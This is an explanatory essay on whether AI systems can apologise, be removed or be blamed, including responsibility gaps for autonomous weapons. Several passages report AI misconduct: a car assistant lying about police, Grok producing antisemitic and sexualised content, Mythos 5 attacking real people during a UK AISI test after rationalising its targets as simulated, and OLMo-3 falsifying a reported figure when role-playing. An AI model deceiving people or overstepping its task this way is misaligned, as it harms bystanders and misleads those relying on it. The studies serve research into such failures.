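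Only a few studies looked at unethical behaviour, which is where people would most want an apology. In one, a car's voice assistant tried to keep the car's speed down by lying to the driver about police ahead. Of the responses the researchers tested, saying nothing about the lie repaired trust most, and an apology that admitted a moral wrong repaired it least. The researchers suggested that the admission clashed with people's belief that a machine is not a moral agent.

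An apology that restores an official's trust in a faulty system may lead her to check its recommendations less carefully. Harland and colleagues warn of this danger, but found only one study that measured whether users' trust matched what the system could do.

### Four ways to remove a system

An organisation can switch off a faulty system, roll it back to an earlier version, retrain it, or replace it. Dismissing an official stops her from repeating her mistake in that office, but how well these measures prevent a system from repeating its mistake depends on where the fault lies.

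Switching off an AI system works for as long as it stays off. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok's public account stopped producing text, and later images, during the antisemitism scandal of July 2025. xAI then partially rolled back a recent update that had been active for 16 hours, removing the parts that had caused the trouble. According to the company's statement, quoted in The Post Millennial, the fault lay in code outside the language model. If so, retiring the model would have left the fault in place. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it dismissed the official for a problem caused by a form that everybody used.

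Unlike dismissal, retraining lets a supplier correct the same fault in every copy it controls. But retraining can miss the fault or introduce a new one, so somebody has to test the result. Harland and colleagues' system ties an apology to this kind of correction. It traces a bad outcome to the actions that led to it and increases the penalty on those actions, making the system less likely to repeat them. They have tried it only on simulated users.

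A successor model may also share its predecessor's faults, particularly if the same company trained it on much the same data.

### The copies that keep running

A dismissed official stops making decisions unless she finds another job, but an AI system removed from one office can keep running in others. If a supplier has sold the same system to twenty benefits offices and one switches it off, the system will go on making the same mistakes in the other nineteen. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model whatever the developer decides.

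Restricting Grok in one place did not stop it from producing sexualised images elsewhere. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account on X between 31 December and 8 January. X then limited image generation there to paying users, which cut the number sharply, and later announced a ban on requests for real people in revealing clothes. When nine Reuters reporters tested Grok in February, the public account no longer produced sexualised images in the same numbers, but the separate Grok chatbot still made them, even after the reporters told it that the pictures would humiliate the people shown.

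In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. Virginia alleges that users could still create such images through Grok's app and website after xAI announced its limits, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, says it tightened protections promptly.

### Who bears the loss, and who is satisfied

None of the four measures is known to harm the system. Sparrow's point that a machine cannot suffer applies to all of them, and so does Schmitz and Bryson's point that an operator can delete its memory of a penalty. During the July scandal, Grok produced a joke about Musk "mindwiping" it that night, but the joke doesn't show that Grok felt dread, just as the December note didn't show regret.

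The owner bears any loss, and may sometimes gain. X first restricted Grok's image tools by charging for them, which Virginia alleges let Musk's companies profit from the abuse.

It is harder to say whether removal satisfies the person harmed, and the evidence comes from only a few cases. Lemkin recovered his data and heard from the chief executive, but he told Fortune that apps built with such tools were "not quite there today" for many commercial uses. The British MP Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her that she says users made with Grok, so the restrictions evidently did not satisfy her. The two states also want more than a fix. Their suits blame the companies' design choices for Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), and Virginia is asking for penalties and the companies' gains.

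Dismissal also shows the victim that somebody judged the conduct unacceptable. Retiring a model rarely shows this, because developers replace models all the time. xAI had already scheduled a new version of Grok for the day after the account stopped posting in July 2025, so it would have replaced the old version even if that version had not praised Hitler.

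## Could an AI system be blamed in some other sense?

People hold one another responsible through apologies and dismissals, but also by getting angry, complaining to third parties, withdrawing their trust and demanding money. Some philosophers think that people could sensibly direct at least some of these responses at an AI system, even one that can't apologise or be removed from office. Others think it makes little sense to direct any of them at a machine.

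### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Sparrow is among the sceptics. He thinks holding someone responsible for a wrong partly means regarding them as a fit target for punishment, and he sees no sense in punishing a machine that cannot suffer. If the benefits office deletes or retrains a system that feels nothing, it has only carried out a repair.

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, defend blaming AI but accept much of this. In their view, something harms its target only if it causes painful experiences, frustrates a desire, sets back an interest or lowers the target's quality of life. They think today's AI systems feel no pain, and they find it unclear what an interest or a quality of life would be for such a system. They believe AI systems can have desires. But blame upsets people because nearly everyone wants to avoid it, and Altehenger and Menges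 see no good reason to assume that AI systems want to avoid it too.

One objection to Sparrow is that courts fine companies, which also feel nothing, and few people consider those fines meaningless. Sparrow could reply that a fine costs the company's owners money, whereas a penalty applied only to a machine would leave nobody worse off. That reply seems right about penalties, but people also blame those they cannot penalise, such as a dead relative who treated them badly, so blame may involve more than punishment.

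### Correcting a system without blaming it

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue that an AI system can be the source of a harm without deserving blame for it.

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings can affect each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside prompt. It is adaptable if its experience can alter the rules by which it changes state. A pendulum swings by itself but doesn't respond to its surroundings, so it fails the test. The benefits system would probably pass if it took in new records, ran checks overnight and learned from past cases.

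Whether something passes also depends on how closely the observer looks. Floridi and Sanders discuss a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Judged only by its moves, it is a player that improves with practice, but someone who reads its program sees fixed instructions updating some stored numbers. They therefore require the observer to choose a "level of abstraction", which means stating in advance which features count.

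Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent that can do things that cause moral good or evil. Their definition does not mention intentions, feelings or free will. They imagine watching two agents in a hospital, one of which kills a patient while the other cures her. Both actions matter morally, and they think this remains true when we learn that one of the agents is a machine.

Floridi and Sanders then call such a machine "accountable" but not responsible. People may monitor and modify it, disconnect it, or delete it without keeping a copy, but they shouldn't blame it. Floridi and Sanders compare it to a rescue dog, which can be the source of a good deed although nobody thinks it is morally responsible. This view is attractive because it lets people deal with a harmful system straight away, without first finding a guilty human, who may not exist.

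However, this kind of accountability requires much less than the one Bovens defined, because the system doesn't have to justify itself to anybody. Engineers also monitor, modify and scrap faulty lifts, and no one thinks the lifts are moral agents. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a lift does what its designers intended or else breaks, whereas the designers' intentions may not explain what an adaptable system does. That is a good reason to investigate the system as well as its designers. But investigators could do so without calling the system accountable, a label that risks creating the kind of ethics sink Schmitz and Bryson warn about.

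### The comparison with companies

People already blame some things that aren't human. They say an oil company lied or a bank cheated its customers, and they don't always mean that a particular employee did. Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that AI systems could come to be responsible in much the same way.

List's requirements, as Altehenger and Menges report them, come in three stages. Something is an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. To be a moral agent, it must also be able to make moral judgements and respond to them. To be responsible for a particular act, it must meet conditions of knowledge and control like those philosophers apply to people. List admits that such a system would be technically hard to build, but he sees no reason in principle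 why it could not run on electronic hardware.

The comparison works only if companies are agents and "the company decided" isn't just shorthand for what its directors decided. List and Philip Pettit have argued that a company can reach a conclusion most of its directors reject, using cases like this one. Suppose three directors agree to close a production line if it is dangerous and they cannot repair it. Ana thinks it is dangerous and beyond repair. Ben thinks it is dangerous but repairable. Carla thinks it is safe, but that nobody could repair it if it were dangerous. Two of the three think that the line is dangerous, and two think that it is beyond repair. If the board votes on each reason separately, the company closes the line, although Ben and Carla would both have kept it open.

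Critics can answer that the company consists of people. If it starts to do something cruel, Ana or Ben can notice and object, but an AI system has nobody inside it to do that. List replies that responsibility depends on what an agent can do, not on what it consists of. A company whose directors never listened to objections would have people inside it but still be bad at responding to moral reasons. In practice, though, companies get their understanding of morality from their members, and an AI system would have to get it some other way.

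In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that even a robot with all the right abilities would not be responsible, because of how it came to have its values. If a hypnotist implants new values in someone overnight, it seems unfair to blame that person for acting on them the next morning. Engineers give a robot its values in a similar way. But parents and teachers also give children values that the children did not choose, and most children grow up to be responsible adults. The difference may be that people can question their upbringing and partly reject it. If so, the argument would be weaker against a robot that could do the same.

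### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, rejects the common view that a machine cannot be a moral agent because it lacks conscious experience. Semler asks what abilities moral agency requires and then whether a given candidate has them, whatever is going on inside it. In one thought experiment, an extraterrestrial called TJ arrives on Earth, speaks English and gets along with people. Philosophers have to decide whether TJ is a moral agent before it may move freely in society. Semler asks whether it would matter if TJ's brain contained gummy worms, or if somebody had designed TJ in a laboratory.

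Semler concludes that consciousness is not necessary for moral agency. This is easier to accept for some duties than for others. An unconscious system could in principle recognise that it had promised something, or that two claimants in the same circumstances should get the same payment. It is less clear whether a system that has never felt anything could understand why two months without money is bad for the woman. It could know that people in her position lose sleep, borrow from relatives and risk eviction, but philosophers have not settled whether knowing such facts is enough to understand suffering.

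Semler also distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can act wrongly, while a responsible moral agent can also be responsible for what it does. A young child who hits his sister may illustrate the difference, since he has done something wrong but is not yet fully to blame for it. If an AI system were only a deontic moral agent, it could do wrong without anyone being responsible. Semler thinks this would be a genuine responsibility gap.

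Semler examined large language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a system for good results) and concluded that existing AI systems are neither kind of agent. One reason Semler gives is that they have no mental states. Some philosophers think that something has beliefs if treating it as a believer is a good way to make sense of its behaviour. Others think it needs internal states that represent things in the world. Semler argues that AI systems meet neither standard, and that they also lack moral understanding and respond too little to moral reasons. Altehenger and Menges, by contrast, assume that many present systems have simple versions of beliefs and desires. If Semler is right, today's systems do not even meet List's conditions for being agents.

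The thesis dates from January 2025, and AI systems have since become far more capable. Greater capability doesn't refute it, because a system could become much better at its work without acquiring a mental state. But the claim that present systems barely respond to moral reasons is partly about their behavior, so it needs checking against newer systems.

Semler argues that even a machine that qualified as a responsible moral agent could not fill certain roles in the moral community, because it would lack consciousness. So one could accept that a future system was to blame for stopping the woman's payments and still want a human being to answer to her.

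### What blame is for

Altehenger and Menges try to avoid the question of whether AI systems deserve blame by asking what blame does for people and whether blaming an AI system could do the same. If it could, people have a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that stronger ones may outweigh.

Blame serves partly to change the behaviour of whoever receives it. An AI system could pass complaints to a human supervisor, who would adjust it, or it could learn from the complaints directly. Altehenger and Menges think this might work even better on machines than on people. People often agree that they should change and then don't, or look for someone else to blame. Altehenger and Menges expect a system that has learned from a complaint to act on what it learned.

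Blame also starts conversations about what went wrong. Altehenger and Menges say current AI systems cannot take a full part in these conversations because they cannot explain or justify how they reached a decision. But people still discuss the wrongs of slaveholders who died long ago, and learn from it. In the same way, pedestrians could discuss a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly ahead of pedestrian safety.

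Pedestrians who blame such a car also protest how it treats them and show others what they care about. Altehenger and Menges describe a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who objects loudly shows the other customers that she is on their side, even if the robot doesn't understand her.

Finally, blame helps people manage their relationships. Altehenger and Menges draw on T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that blaming someone involves recognising that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitude to them accordingly. An employer who learns that his butler has been careless with the staff rota gives the job to somebody else. If an AI system draws up the rota and stops maintaining it properly, the employer can likewise stop relying on the system.

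Kureha worries that robot apologies let the real culprit escape responsibility, and the same worry applies to blaming AI systems. Altehenger and Menges take the worry seriously and accept that people should sometimes blame only the company. In other cases, they reply, nobody else is to blame, so anger at the AI system cannot distract from a real culprit. Sometimes the culprit is miles away and the victim needs support immediately. They add that blaming an innocent person is unfair because it hurts her, whereas blaming an AI system hurts nobody.

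These replies are more convincing in the restaurant case than in the benefits case. The diner can shout at the robot and still write to the company the next day. The woman whose payments stopped may not know who built or configured the system, and the office has good reason to let her keep blaming the software. In these examples, blaming the company or the office would achieve nearly everything that blaming the AI does, and the company or office could also explain itself and change its methods. A person can protest against a car's priorities while holding the manufacturer responsible for them.

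### Judging an action harmful and doing it anyway

An incident in July 2026 bears on several of these theories. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on a cybersecurity exercise when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In its written reasoning, the model had described its targets as simulated. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

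Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation, where the model could not reach anybody. They took the model's summary of its own earlier work and added more and more evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the attack. When asked, with about four added pieces of evidence, it said more often than not that the attack would do harm and was not part of its task. But when it carried on, it attacked in every run, even with sixteen pieces added. Also adding an explicit statement that it must not attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models the researchers tested this way also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people.

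So an AI system can give the right moral answer without acting on it. A good answer in conversation is therefore poor evidence that a system meets List's or Semler's conditions. This failure to act also counts against the idea that AI systems would be free of the human weaknesses that make blame ineffective. Mythos 5 produced something like excuses. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that its target was an AI system, although human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. The justifications that the researchers judged clearly invalid all supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning".

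However, the experiment does not show that the model knew it was doing wrong at the time. The researchers asked their questions separately from the task, and in many of the attacking runs the models' written reasoning never mentioned harm to real people. The problem may partly be inattention, and a person who failed in this way might be forgetful rather than callous. *SEAM* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a computer for a user, and interrupted one just before it confirmed a booking to ask whether it should go ahead. When the fact that made the booking harmful was on the current page, the agent answered "stop" in 29 to 45% of the harmful cases, and the question made it less likely to confirm. When it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier, it answered "stop" in only 2 to 14%.

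The experiment also doesn't show that all AI systems behave this way. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. All their scenarios involved cybersecurity, so they also don't know how far the findings extend to other work.

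An experiment on small open models suggests that training strongly affects whether a model acts as it says others should. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave models short moral dilemmas in two forms, asking either what a character should do or what the model would do in her place. In one dilemma, a hospital administrator called Dana will keep her job only if she reports an average waiting time of under 30 minutes, and the true figure is 38. OLMo-3 consistently judged that Dana should report 38, but when playing Dana it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs. Some other models showed no such gap. Two of the models were built from the same original network, and only the one that Meta had trained further showed the gap.

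The gap narrowed when models reasoned about what was at stake before acting. But Reblitz-Richardson also wrote dilemmas in which following a written rule would hurt an absent third party, and in these the same kind of reasoning still pushed two of the models towards the rule. Similarly, an official who cut off a claimant because the manual required it would be responding to the manual and not to the reasons for having one.

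### Having a job without being to blame

Calling an AI system responsible doesn't require claiming any of this for it. Companies often advertise "responsible AI", and the responsibilities usually belong to the people who build and run the system. Daniela Vacek (2025), in *Responsible artificial intelligence?*, argues that the phrase can also apply to the system itself if it refers to role responsibility, a notion that requires few philosophical assumptions.

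Role responsibility is responsibility for a job. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a sea captain, who is responsible for the safety of his ship. He has this responsibility even when nothing has gone wrong, so having it does not mean he is to blame for anything. In this sense, the benefits system could be responsible for comparing claimants' records, and the official for checking its recommendations.

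One could object that this view is too broad, because it seems to give responsibilities to any device with a function. A smoke alarm, for example, would be responsible for detecting smoke. A defender could accept that and reply that the label is still useful, because it gives people a standard for judging the system's work and makes them specify which tasks the system has and which the staff keep. The benefits office might then discover that it had given nobody the job of checking whether claimants had really moved.

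A captain's role gives others a reason to demand an explanation from him, and perhaps to blame him, if he neglects his ship. But a role alone cannot make an AI system able to explain itself or deserve blame, so when the system fails in its role, the demand for an explanation has to go to whoever gave it the job.

### What legal personality would add

A legal system could also make AI systems liable before philosophers agree on whether they can be blamed. It could do this by making them legal persons, which can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River one in 2017. That same year, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Commission did not adopt the idea.

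The problem of many hands could leave the woman in the example unsure whom to sue. If the AI system had legal personality, she could sue it directly. List suggests that AI systems should be backed by assets, financial guarantees or insurance, so that they or their legal representatives could pay fines and compensation.

Legal personality would not make the system morally responsible. A newborn baby is a legal person and can inherit a house, but nobody blames babies. The law grants legal personality because it is convenient, whether or not the recipient understands what it did or could have acted otherwise. A court could order the system to pay the woman's rent arrears, but the order would not affect any argument about whether the system deserved blame.

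Legal personality could also make it harder to get compensation. The system's money would have to come from somebody, presumably the supplier or the office. If they gave it very little and the law treated it as the only defendant, the woman could win her case and collect almost nothing, while the organisations that profited from the system kept their money. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting a minimum level of insurance for the system. But they could equally require the office or the supplier to carry that insurance, and she would then be compensated without the software being made a legal person.

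## Can an officer take responsibility for what nobody foresaw?

Compulsory insurance would pay the woman's rent arrears, but nobody would have to explain to her why the payments stopped. A person could take on that duty, and others, by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a system does. Philosophers have developed this idea mainly for autonomous weapons.

Suppose an army guards a supply road with an autonomous gun. The gun fires without human approval when it classifies a vehicle as an attacker, and it keeps learning from the traffic. Before the gun enters service, the colonel in command studies the test results, limits it to one stretch of road and signs a statement accepting responsibility for everything it does. Three months later it fires on a minibus and kills six farm workers. Investigators discover that the gun had learned to treat a certain way of slowing down as the start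 of an ambush. No reasonable test would have shown that this would happen.

The effect the colonel's signature can have depends on what was missing without it. If somebody was already to blame, the army didn't need the colonel to volunteer to take responsibility.

### Did the gun leave a gap?

Applied to the six deaths, the argument for a responsibility gap goes like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have known that it might happen.
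2. Nobody who built, tested or deployed the gun had that control or that knowledge.
3. The gun itself cannot be to blame.
4. Therefore nobody is to blame for the deaths.

Sparrow adds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for wrongful killings, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) separates this objection from worries that the weapons will spread or that governments will abuse them. Those worries depend on circumstances, whereas the responsibility gap would supposedly arise whenever autonomous weapons are used.

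*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that responsibility doesn't require control. It gives the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. She can't control the car during the seizure, but the chapter holds her responsible because she knew about the danger, weighed it and chose to drive. In the same way, the colonel knew that the gun might kill civilians, weighed that against the danger to her convoys, and chose to deploy it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon report the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's similar argument that a commander who can't control whether a weapon does harm can still control the risk that it will.

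The comparison with epilepsy doesn't establish that the colonel is to blame. Every driver knows she might kill someone, but nobody blames a careful driver for an accident she couldn't have avoided. The driver with epilepsy seems to deserve blame because she took an unjustified risk. If the gun was less likely to kill civilians than the frightened young soldiers it replaced, the colonel's risk may have been justified. The chapter calls the colonel only a candidate for punishment, which leaves open whether she should be punished. But someone who took a justified risk with proper care doesn't seem to be a candidate either.

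The chapter also concedes that a responsibility gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Whether the colonel's case qualifies depends on how specific her foresight had to be. She could foresee that the gun might kill civilians, but not that it would mistake a slowing minibus for an ambush.

Even if there were a gap, it probably wouldn't be a moral tragedy, according to the chapter. Blame helps prevent further harm and affirms that the victims mattered, but engineers could prevent a repetition by correcting the gun, and a funeral could honour the dead. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022) likewise discusses whether people should sometimes overcome their wish to blame someone. This argument is persuasive about punishment but less so about explanation, because a funeral doesn't give the workers' families anyone to question.

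### Which comes first, the facts or the blaming?

Oimann and Tollon attribute the trouble to how people think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology. They trace the dispute to an older one about which comes first, being responsible or being a proper target of blame.

On one view, the colonel's responsibility depends on facts about her, such as what she knew and controlled, and others may blame her only if those facts warrant it. Sparrow takes this view and finds nobody responsible. Himmelreich shares it but thinks control over the risk is enough for responsibility, so he finds no gap.

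The other view goes back to Peter Strawson, who argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that our practice of holding one another responsible, including reactions such as resentment, determines what responsibility is. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh take roughly this approach to AI. They see no gap either, because they expect the practice to adapt to new machines as it has to other things. Oimann and Tollon, who take no position on whether the gap exists, found no author who shared Strawson's starting point and still believed in it.

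An obvious objection to Strawson's view is that toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them. Defenders of the view usually answer that blame must also be fitting, but it is then hard to explain what makes blame fitting without referring to what the toddler knew and controlled.

If responsibility depends on the colonel's knowledge and control, her signature cannot make her responsible, because signing a form didn't help her foresee anything. If responsibility depends on a practice, an army could try to start one in which whoever signs for a weapon takes the blame for it. The army would still have to show that blaming her was fitting, and her signature may not be a good enough reason.

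### Too many people to question

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI causes harm, the usual problem is that too many people are responsible, in the sense of answerable rather than blameworthy. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this answerability "strict" because she need not have done anything wrong.

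Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but most people would find him callous if he told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this reaction with an idea from John Gardner, a philosopher of law, who held that a reason for doing something remains even after one fails to do it. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, and couldn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. The driver had a duty to guard against hitting people. He can't undo the accident, so he should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents.

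Kiener offers this argument as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as conclusive proof. His later book, Kiener (2025), centres on it and uses strict answerability to solve the "Lorry Driver Paradox", a set of three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true.

Many people meet Kiener's conditions in the case of the gun. Engineers wrote the learning software, testers chose the scenarios, officials certified the weapon and the colonel picked the road. Each contributed to the deaths, and each had a duty to guard against the gun shooting civilians. In Kiener's view, the involvement of others excuses none of them, because responsibility is not like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. If two assassins each fire a fatal bullet at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death.

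When several small contributions add up to a harm, every contributor is still answerable, though those who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer. He excuses only those who would have caused the harm but didn't. Suppose the gun had a backup targeting program that had the same flaw and would have fired if the main program hadn't. The programmer who wrote the backup would not be answerable for the deaths, because it never ran.

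This abundance creates a practical problem. The farm workers' families cannot question two hundred engineers, testers and officials, but singling out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. A volunteer solves this problem because, Kiener suggests, a person who takes responsibility lets others hold her answerable without treating her unfairly. On this view, the colonel's signature identifies someone the families may fairly approach, without creating any new responsibility.

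Someone could object that the families may want a culprit as well as an explanation, and that answerability doesn't give them a culprit. Kiener replies that once people have a fair way of making one another answer, it's unclear what further need blame would meet, though he leaves room for blame if the answers reveal a fault. John Danaher might not be satisfied, because he believes, as Oimann and Tollon recount, that people naturally want to punish someone for a harm and that AI will often leave them with no suitable target. But that desire doesn't justify punishing someone who isn't a suitable target.

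### The blank cheque

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that blaming the machine is pointless and that it would be unfair to blame a person who neither did nor endorsed what it did. They propose that a person of high military or political standing volunteer to accept the blame in advance for whatever the machines do, normal or abnormal, even if only her agreement connects her to their actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility. In exchange for the prestige of a high office, she gives up some of her freedom to events she can't predict.

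Champagne and Tonkens had in mind robots more independent than the colonel's gun, which could choose their own goals and reject their instructions. For anything less autonomous, they think the people who program or activate it are already responsible. They don't recommend using the more independent robots, but they claim that if an army does, someone can fairly take the blame.

The proposal is partly meant to discourage reckless use. A commander who would face punishment for a robot's crimes has good reason to check that it behaves properly, and to refuse to sign if she is unsure. If nobody will sign, the army shouldn't deploy it. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since a general refusal might stop the weapons' development. They would also give the signatory any praise for what the robots do well, to make the exchange fairer.

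A cynic might say that after each massacre the army would punish the officer who signed and find another. One reply is that people learn from the past, so fewer officers should volunteer to sign after each disaster. That may be true of officers who expect punishment, but an ambitious officer who thinks the last disaster was a fluke may sign anyway.

### Can she accept blame for something she didn't do?

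Champagne and Tonkens expect readers to object that a person is to blame only for what she caused. They answer that people can create a connection by agreement. The word "chair", for example, refers to chairs only because speakers accept that it does. They also point to the ship's captain, who accepts blame for the officers' conduct as part of the job, even when nobody can trace that conduct to the captain.

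The analogy with words is weak. If all English speakers agreed to call chairs "tables", then "table" would be the right word for a chair. But if everyone agreed to blame the colonel for the six deaths, it would still make sense to ask whether she had done anything wrong. The captain is a better comparison, but captains can usually train, supervise and discipline their officers. When a captain could have done nothing to prevent the harm, accepting blame looks more like the ritual Thompson noticed among political leaders.

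The colonel helped to cause the deaths because she deployed the gun. A defence minister who had signed for every gun in the army but had never heard of this road would not have helped to cause them. The colonel's difficulty is that she seems to have caused the deaths without fault.

Before making his argument about abundance, Kiener raised a dilemma for the blank cheque. Blaming someone, unlike being sad or disappointed, means finding fault with her. If the colonel was careless, she is to blame whether or not she signed. If she was careful, signing doesn't make her careless. Either way, the signature doesn't affect whether she is blameworthy. He compared this to hatred, which doesn't become fitting just because someone declares herself worthy of it.

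This seems right, and it means that signing a blank cheque cannot make an officer blameworthy. But the signature might still create another kind of responsibility. A woman who guarantees her brother's loan must repay it if he defaults, even though he is the one who broke his promise to the bank.

### Is she liable?

The guarantor is liable without being to blame, and the colonel could be too. Whether she is liable depends on the law and on exactly what she signed. If she had promised to pay compensation, a court might enforce the promise, but her savings might not be enough to compensate six families. A statute could make the army pay instead.

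Criminal punishment is harder to justify. Some offences require no proof of fault, but they mostly concern lesser matters, such as breaches of safety rules, and convictions for them carry little shame. A conviction for killing six civilians would disgrace the colonel for life. Defenders of such offences also argue that those who profit from a dangerous activity should be liable for the harm it causes, but the colonel hardly profits from the gun, which she was using to protect her soldiers.

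IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long had doctrines for assigning responsibility when people commit wrongs by directing others. These might apply to a colonel who sent the gun out to terrorise a village, but they fit this colonel badly because she didn't want the gun to shoot farm workers and took steps to prevent it.

### Was she free to refuse?

Champagne and Tonkens call acceptance a "nonnegotiable condition" of the commander's post, but they also say that consent must be informed and unforced. Someone forced to sign would not be liable, and the person who forced her arguably would be. The two requirements are consistent in principle, because nobody has to become a commander, but they conflict in practice. The colonel may have served for twenty years before the army acquired the gun. If refusing to sign would end her career, she still has a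 choice, but it is hard to say how severe the consequences of refusing must be before a choice is no longer free.

It is also unclear how well informed the colonel can be about events that nobody can predict. People do sometimes accept unknown outcomes within a known range, as the guarantor does when she agrees to a loan of fixed size, but the colonel's commitment has no such limit. Champagne and Tonkens accept this because the commitment still makes clear who is responsible. That helps anyone who wants to hold the colonel accountable, but it doesn't make her any better informed about what she is agreeing to.

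They draw support from medicine, where a patient who consents to an operation takes on some responsibility for its risks. However, the patient mostly accepts a risk to himself. If the operation goes wrong despite good care, he has given up his right to complain, but nobody blames him for his injury. The colonel is accepting a risk to farm workers, who have not consented to it.

Her consent would be more real if she could decide whether to sign for each deployment. Kiener thought this would bring the gap back, because she might decline and leave nobody responsible. Champagne and Tonkens have a good reply, which is that if she declines, the gun is not deployed and there is nothing to be responsible for. But the reply works only if her refusal stops the deployment. If her general can find a more willing colonel, or order the deployment without a signature, her refusal protects only her.

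### The moral gambit

*A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) examines a later version of the idea, which Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022. They say that people who use an autonomous weapon take a "moral gambit", hoping that the weapon will do nothing unexpected and accepting moral responsibility if it does.

Taddeo and Blanchard try to avoid some of the blank cheque's problems. They worry that responsibility assigned by rank exists in name only and produces scapegoats. So on their view a person must take the gambit willingly, as an individual, and it cannot come with a post. Commanders, designers and developers all take it. The armed forces must also help people make the decision properly, by buying systems that people can interpret, giving decision-makers a high level of technical understanding, weighing risks against benefits before each use, auditing the systems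 and having a process for putting mistakes right.

Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. Because the colonel's gun is lethal, she would be risking other people's lives, and her willingness to take the blame does not make that acceptable. Civilians are supposed to be immune from attack. Enemy soldiers may have given up their right not to be attacked, but Taddeo and Blanchard think even they can expect that anyone who kills them will do so on purpose. On this view, the colonel should never have had the chance to sign.

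Suppose instead that the army's weapon only disables engines. It stops the minibus on a slope, and the bus rolls into a reservoir, where the six workers drown. Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by their purpose, not their effects, so this one counts as non-lethal. They would let the colonel take the gambit if the army had reduced the risk of deaths as far as possible. She has now lost the gambit, and they would hold her morally responsible.

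Kiener's point about fault applies here too. If deploying the weapon was reasonable and she was careful, it isn't obvious what she did wrong. Taddeo and Blanchard could answer that she is to blame for taking the gamble. But suppose another colonel took the same gamble, deploying the same weapon on the next road with the same information, and nothing happened. Nobody would blame her. Either the gamble was wrong and both colonels acted wrongly, or it was reasonable and the first was only unlucky, although she has far more to explain than the second.

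### What would the army do with her signature?

Chomanski doubts that the gambit would mean much in real armies. He imagines an officer, Jay, who takes the gambit and loses. If Jay is morally responsible for serious damage, Chomanski argues, he should face some adverse consequence, even if it isn't a legal penalty, unless there is an excellent reason to spare him. Otherwise his responsibility would neither properly address the past harm nor give the next officer much reason to be careful.

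Recent history doesn't suggest that Jay would face much punishment. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, along with seven children and two other adults. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to stop an attack by Islamic State, then admitted in September that it was a mistake. Its investigation found no violations of the law and left any discipline to commanders. Two senior commanders recommended punishing nobody, and the defence secretary approved their recommendation. Chomanski also cites a 2014 report by Amnesty International, which found that American commanders decided whether a case against their own troops went to trial, and that troops had little reason to report one another.

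The Kabul case doesn't show what happens when an officer volunteers to take the blame, because none had. If an officer had signed, journalists would at least have had a name to ask about. But Chomanski expects little outside pressure, because voters and politicians know little about military affairs and reporters depend on officials for access. The officers deciding whether to punish an officer who had signed might well be the ones who had asked her to sign.

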